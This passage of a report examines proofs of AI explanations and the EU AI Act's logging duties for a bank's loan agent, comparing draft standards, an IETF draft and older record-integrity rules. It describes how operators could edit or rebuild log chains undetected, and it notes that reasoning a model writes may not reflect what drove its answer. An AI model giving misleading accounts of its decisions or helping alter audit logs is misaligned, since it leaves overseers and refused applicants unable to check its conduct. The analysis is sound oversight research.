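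The new scores are also not quite as close to the old ones as the researchers say. To compare the methods, they corrupted some records and measured how reliably each method ranked them below clean ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They write that their method stayed within 0.033 of KNN-Shapley on this scale for every dataset and both tasks. Their results support this for mislabelled records, but for records with added noise, their method was up to 0.076 worse on one dataset and 0.156 better on another.

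As with ExpProof, the proof covers only the declared calculation. The scores measure how useful a record is to a simple classifier based on buckets, which may differ from its usefulness to the model the drug company trains. A hospital that commits to invented patients will still receive a correctly calculated score for them.

### How far the method is from language models

Nobody appears to have published a proof of a LIME or SHAP explanation for a current language model. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024) included KernelSHAP in audits that used multi-party computation, in which several computers calculate a result together without sharing their data. But it extrapolated some of the resource requirements for BERT, an early language model.

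Esposito and colleagues proved that explanations of two image models, the larger with 23,365 parameters, were computed as stated. They used Score-CAM, which masks parts of an image and measures how the model's score changes. They chose it because similar methods use gradients, which take a lot of computation to prove. The proofs for one explanation took about 210 seconds of processor time on a laptop, and combining the proofs of the model's runs into a single proof took another 7,950 seconds. Some steps were not proved, including extracting the internal maps that the system uses to make its masks.

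LIME needs a proved run of the language model for each variant of the input, so proving an explanation that uses 300 variants takes roughly 300 times as long as proving one ordinary output.

| System and model | One run | 300 runs |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 13 billion parameters | 803 s | 67 hours |
| Sable, 32 billion, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 7.7 hours |
| FlashProve, 401 billion, 1,024 tokens | about 9 s | 46 minutes |

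These figures leave out the proof of LIME's own calculations. FlashProve checks a single token by default, which is enough if the model answers "approve" or "refuse" with one token. Solberg puts FlashProve's proofs at about 18.8 MB per request, so the proofs for one explanation would total 5.6 GB. With Sable, they would total about 39 GiB.

The number of runs also matters for secrecy. FlashProve's commitment to the hidden weights can serve at most 688,127 batches of up to 24 runs, or about 53,000 explanations. Solberg says that about 20,000 Sable proofs could reveal secret weights, and a bank using Sable would produce that many in only 67 explanations. Song avoids such a limit by hiding the weights again in every proof, but has so far completed the main proof only for a small model.

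300 variants may also be far too few for a credit file in plain text. ExpProof's datasets had at most 23 features, while such a file can contain thousands of words, any of which LIME might remove.

The bank could more easily prove that the model wrote a particular reason, because one Sable proof covers a whole reply, including any reasoning in it. But the reasoning a model writes often leaves out what influenced its answer, so the proof would give the applicant little assurance that this was the real reason.

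Other work tries to prove that an explanation is correct. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) studied how a model the size of GPT-2 chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. A solver, a program that checks logical statements exhaustively, confirmed that a circuit with three connections made the same choice as a simple written rule on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. It also confirmed that each connection was necessary for some prompts and that small changes to the circuit's final internal values did not alter the choice. The checks took 67 seconds.

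To get this result, Somani had to replace some of the model's attention heads (the parts that select which earlier words to use) with short programs. The proof therefore applies only to the altered model and those prompts. For the closely related task of choosing a closing bracket, the only circuit that matched exactly kept all 144 of the model's attention heads.

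## What laws and standards require of AI logs

The bank doesn't have to protect its log with any of these methods unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires it. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the main law on logs for a loan agent in Europe. Its logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own loan agent is both.

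### The logging duties in the AI Act

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The system must be able to record events that help identify risks and substantial changes, help the provider monitor the system after release, and help the deployer monitor its operation. The article does not list these events, so the provider of the loan agent has to decide whether a request for a credit file is one of them.

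Only remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, has a minimum list of what must be logged. These systems must be able to record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The list does not include the input from searches that found no match.

Other articles govern what happens to the log afterwards.

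| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Explain in the instructions, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 21 | Provider | Give authorities access to those logs on a reasoned request |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

The retention period for logs has to suit the system's purpose, so it may be longer than six months, and other laws can change it. Banks keep these logs with the documents that financial services law already requires. The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years, so an auditor in the third year could read how the provider designed a loan agent, but the log of a particular refusal might be gone.

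### Whether the Act requires tamper evidence or completeness

None of these articles requires logs to be tamper-evident or complete. The Act does require instructions for use to be complete, and training data to be complete as far as possible.

The closest provision is Article 15, on cybersecurity, which requires systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Editing the log of a past refusal alters none of these, at least on a literal reading, and the bank's own administrators are not third parties. A 2026 amendment, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets some systems satisfy Article 15 by meeting the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on digital products. That law protects stored data only against changes that the user, presumably the bank in this case, has not authorised.

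The Act also punishes anyone who gives authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. The maximum fine for a large company is €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This rule should cover a doctored log, but the authority has to detect the change first. Gans and Holden showed that a penalty has little effect on someone who can easily erase the evidence.

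A bank therefore appears to meet the Act's logging duties if it logs suitable events in an ordinary editable database and keeps the logs for long enough.

### When the duties begin

No high-risk system has to comply with Article 12 yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's third annex, such as credit scoring. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the start moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the delay to the late arrival of standards, guidance and national authorities.

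Systems on the market before the deadline are exempt until their design changes significantly. A bank that launches its loan agent in November 2027 could use it for years without an Article 12 log. If one unit is on the market before the deadline, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

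The European Commission can also limit specific duties, including logging, for AI in regulated products where the product's own rules give at least equal protection. Machinery now falls almost entirely under its own regulation, and the Commission must add matching requirements to that regulation by August 2028.

The new regulation strengthens enforcement in one respect by letting the EU's AI Office, which directly supervises some systems, order an operator to retain all the data and documents the office needs for an assessment. Such an order could stop a routine deletion but could not restore entries the operator had already deleted.

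### The two draft standards

Technical standards are supposed to supply the details that the Act leaves open. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 contains the technical specification, and the European standard prEN 18229-1 builds on it and connects it to the Act. Once the EU officially lists a European standard, authorities presume that providers that follow it meet the corresponding legal requirements. Providers may also comply in other ways.

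| | ISO/IEC 24970 | prEN 18229-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems | Terms, concepts, requirements and guidance for organisations that supply AI systems or put them into service |
| Latest recorded stage | Final draft, at stage 50.20 since 28 August 2026 | Sent out for comment on 28 May 2026 and "Under Approval" on 29 September |
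| Planned European publication | 14 June 2027 | 30 May 2027 |

The scope statements come from ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, and the autumn stages come from Zhao. Both standards were still drafts in the most recent of these records. A final ballot at ISO normally takes about two months, so the international standard may appear well before the European one. If CEN-CENELEC keeps to its date for prEN 18229-1, providers of credit-scoring systems will have about six months to apply it before their duties begin.

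VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from a German association of electrical engineers, summarises the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 clause by clause. The draft requires systems to log events during routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. The entries contain error codes, the severity of the error and the system's response, such as retrying or alerting someone. They also contain times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. Most of this concerns malfunctions, but a scoring model could refuse an applicant because of her postcode without any software error.

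Operators need long-term copies and secure backups only of logs they must keep for legal or regulatory purposes. Each organisation's own governance scheme determines who may read, write or delete entries. Outsiders may receive logs only if they have permission and can guarantee confidentiality, integrity, availability and eventual deletion. In VDE's summary, the explicit guarantee of integrity comes from the auditor who receives the log, while the bank decides which of its own staff may delete entries.

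The same article lists the topics of prEN 18229-1, which follow the Act closely. They include how to use risk management to choose which events to log, what to log for monitoring after release, what the instructions must contain, and the special rules for biometric identification.

The summary mentions no hash chain, witness or second recorder for either standard, but it could have left out such a requirement. Outsiders cannot easily check this or read the exact clauses on integrity, storage and access, which matter most to an auditor, because neither standard is free to read in full. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body, offers the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 for sale. The public pages on prEN 18229-1 give its scope and status but not the wording of its requirements. Zhao could not read either text.

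### An internet draft that requires tamper evidence

A more explicit requirement comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) proposes rules for how AI agents identify themselves and obtain permissions. An IETF working group had adopted the proposal by September 2026, under the name AI Identity Management System (AIMS).

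The July version of the IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026) requires operators to keep durable logs of permission decisions and of later corrections, such as withdrawing a permission. These records "MUST be tamper-evident", and Zhao confirms that the working group kept this requirement. Each entry has at least seven fields, which the table shows filled in for a request by the bank's agent.

| Minimum field | Example |
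|---|---|
| Verified identifier of the agent | Loan agent 2 |
| Person or system it acts for, if any | A loan officer |
| Tool or resource | Credit bureau |
| Requested action and decision | Fetch a credit file, allowed |
| Time and an identifier that links related entries | 10:02, request 88 |
| Risk state that influenced the decision | Normal |
| Later corrections or withdrawals, and their cause | None |

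The log does not show whose credit file the agent requested. Zhao points out that the minimum fields omit an action's arguments, such as the recipient of an email. A request for the applicant's file and one for her husband's would produce entries that differ only in the time and the identifier. The minimum fields also omit the result of the action and the version of the model.

The draft's requirement of tamper evidence is loose, because it prescribes no mechanism and does not specify whose changes must be detectable. A bank that chained its entries but kept all the hashes itself might claim to comply, although its administrators could still change an entry and rebuild the chain. The draft also lets operators set their own retention periods and leaves the criteria for compliance to them and their industries. As Zhao notes, an internet draft creates no legal duty.

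### Three older rules on record integrity

Regulators in other fields have dealt with editable electronic records for decades, and they have chosen different mechanisms.

| Rule | Records it covers | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Orders, messages and accounts of US securities brokers and dealers | Write-once storage, or an audit trail from which the original can be rebuilt |
| 21 CFR Part 11 | Electronic records under US food and drug rules, including records of drug trials | A secure, time-stamped audit trail that does not obscure earlier entries |
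| UN Regulation 157 | Events in cars that can keep their lane without the driver | A fixed list of events, with "adequate protection against manipulation" |

In 1997 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) allowed brokers to keep records electronically if the storage made it impossible to rewrite or erase them. A clerk who wanted to change 21% to 31% could only add a second record, and the original would remain. Since amendments in 2022, brokers may instead use a system that logs every change and deletion, with its time and, where applicable, the person responsible. The system must also automatically verify that its storage processes are complete and accurate.

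That check covers only records that reach the system. In December 2021, J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay the SEC $125 million because its employees had discussed business in WhatsApp messages, texts and personal emails that the firm had not preserved.

Part 11, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in 1997, covers drug makers and other firms the agency regulates. Their computers must record the date and time whenever someone creates, changes or deletes a record, and firms must keep this trail at least as long as the record itself. If a laboratory worker corrects a test result, the old value must remain visible. The trail's reliability depends on the controls around it, and the FDA has repeatedly sent warning letters criticising laboratories where staff could switch the trail off or delete data.

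UN Regulation 157, from 2020, specifies the content of the log in much more detail. The car must record when the automated system switches on and off, when it asks the driver to take over, and when it starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Each entry has a date and a time accurate to one second, and the relevant software version must be identifiable. The data must survive a crash of a specified severity and a loss of power. When the memory is full, new entries may replace only the oldest ones. Because the list of events is fixed, an investigator can notice some gaps, such as a system that switches off twice without switching on in between. The regulation leaves the protection against tampering to the manufacturer, and gives "anti-tampering design" as an example.

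All three rules protect stored records more strongly than the AI Act does. But none requires an outsider to hold a fingerprint of the records, so each still depends heavily on systems that the regulated company designs, buys or runs.

### Keeping records and erasing personal data

An applicant may want the bank to delete her data but later want it as evidence. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives her a right to erasure in many cases and forbids the bank from keeping personal data longer than it needs to. The AI Act requires the bank to keep logs for at least six months, and those logs may contain her income, her debts and her reason for applying.

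The AI Act and the GDPR each make an exception for the other. The AI Act's six-month minimum applies unless other law provides otherwise, "in particular" data protection law, and the European Union's 2026 amendments repeat that the Act does not affect the GDPR. The GDPR does not require erasure where a company needs the data to comply with a legal obligation. The bank can therefore probably refuse to erase a log entry during the first six months, but only so far as it needs the personal data in it to comply, and Article 12 does not require a copy of the whole credit file.

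After six months the bank needs another reason to keep the logs, such as a longer retention period in financial law or a possible lawsuit. Keeping everything for ten years in case someone sues may break the GDPR, but if the bank deletes everything as soon as the law allows, an applicant who complains in the eighth month may find the evidence gone. A bank that wants to avoid an audit could also claim that it deleted the logs to protect her privacy.

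Under the GDPR, she can request a copy of her data. If the bank no longer needs the data but she needs them for a legal claim, she can also require the bank to keep them. Both rights help only if she acts before the bank deletes the entry, and someone who has just been refused may not know that a log exists.

The choice of mechanism also affects this conflict. Data in write-once storage cannot be erased on request until its fixed period ends, so the bank has to choose that period carefully. A hash chain like aiAuthZ's can remain valid after an erasure. A second record is another copy to erase. Zhao would limit who can see it and how long operators keep it.

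### Should rules prescribe the mechanism?

Some engineers want rules to name the exact method for protecting logs. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard format for agent logs, with mandatory fields and a SHA-256 hash chain, partly to address the AI Act's requirements. With a common format, a regulator could check the logs of many banks with one program. Naming a method would also settle in advance what counts as adequate protection. A bank and a rejected applicant are unlikely to agree on that once a dispute has begun.

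Operators also have little reason to pay for evidence that others may use against them, and none of the agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined provided it. According to another individual proposal to the IETF, operators can alter the logs they control. It calls for tamper-evident records for regulators, courts and insurers. Omissions would be detectable, and outsiders could verify the records without the operator's cooperation.

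The older rules show what can go wrong with detailed requirements. The SEC required write-once storage for 25 years, and by the end many brokers kept a separate system just to satisfy the rule while running their business on another. The FDA eased its approach sooner, after complaints that Part 11 raised costs and discouraged new technology. In 2003 it announced that it would use discretion in enforcing several requirements, including the audit trail, and advised firms to base their decisions on risk.

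Requiring a specific mechanism can also create false confidence. The falsified records in Dai and colleagues' experiment would have satisfied a law that required only a hash chain. A single format may suit a bank's agent but not a pacemaker or a car, so the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 allows logging in software, hardware or both and does not prescribe a fixed data structure.

These objections are strongest against rules that name a particular technology. A rule could instead specify whose changes an outsider must be able to detect, and how soon. For example, it could require that an auditor who does not trust the bank's administrators can detect any edit made more than a minute after the event. The bank could comply by using witnesses, sending entries to a store that its regulator controls, or adopting some future method. The SEC's newer option is similar, because it requires that the original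 can be rebuilt but lets the broker choose the technology.

Completeness is harder to regulate this way, because an auditor cannot detect a missing event from the log alone. Zhao suggests guidance that operators should name a second writer for every class of consequential action and routinely compare the two records. This rule concerns who keeps the records, so it would not become outdated when hash functions change. The EU could include it in a standard without amending the AI Act, though providers could still show compliance in another way.
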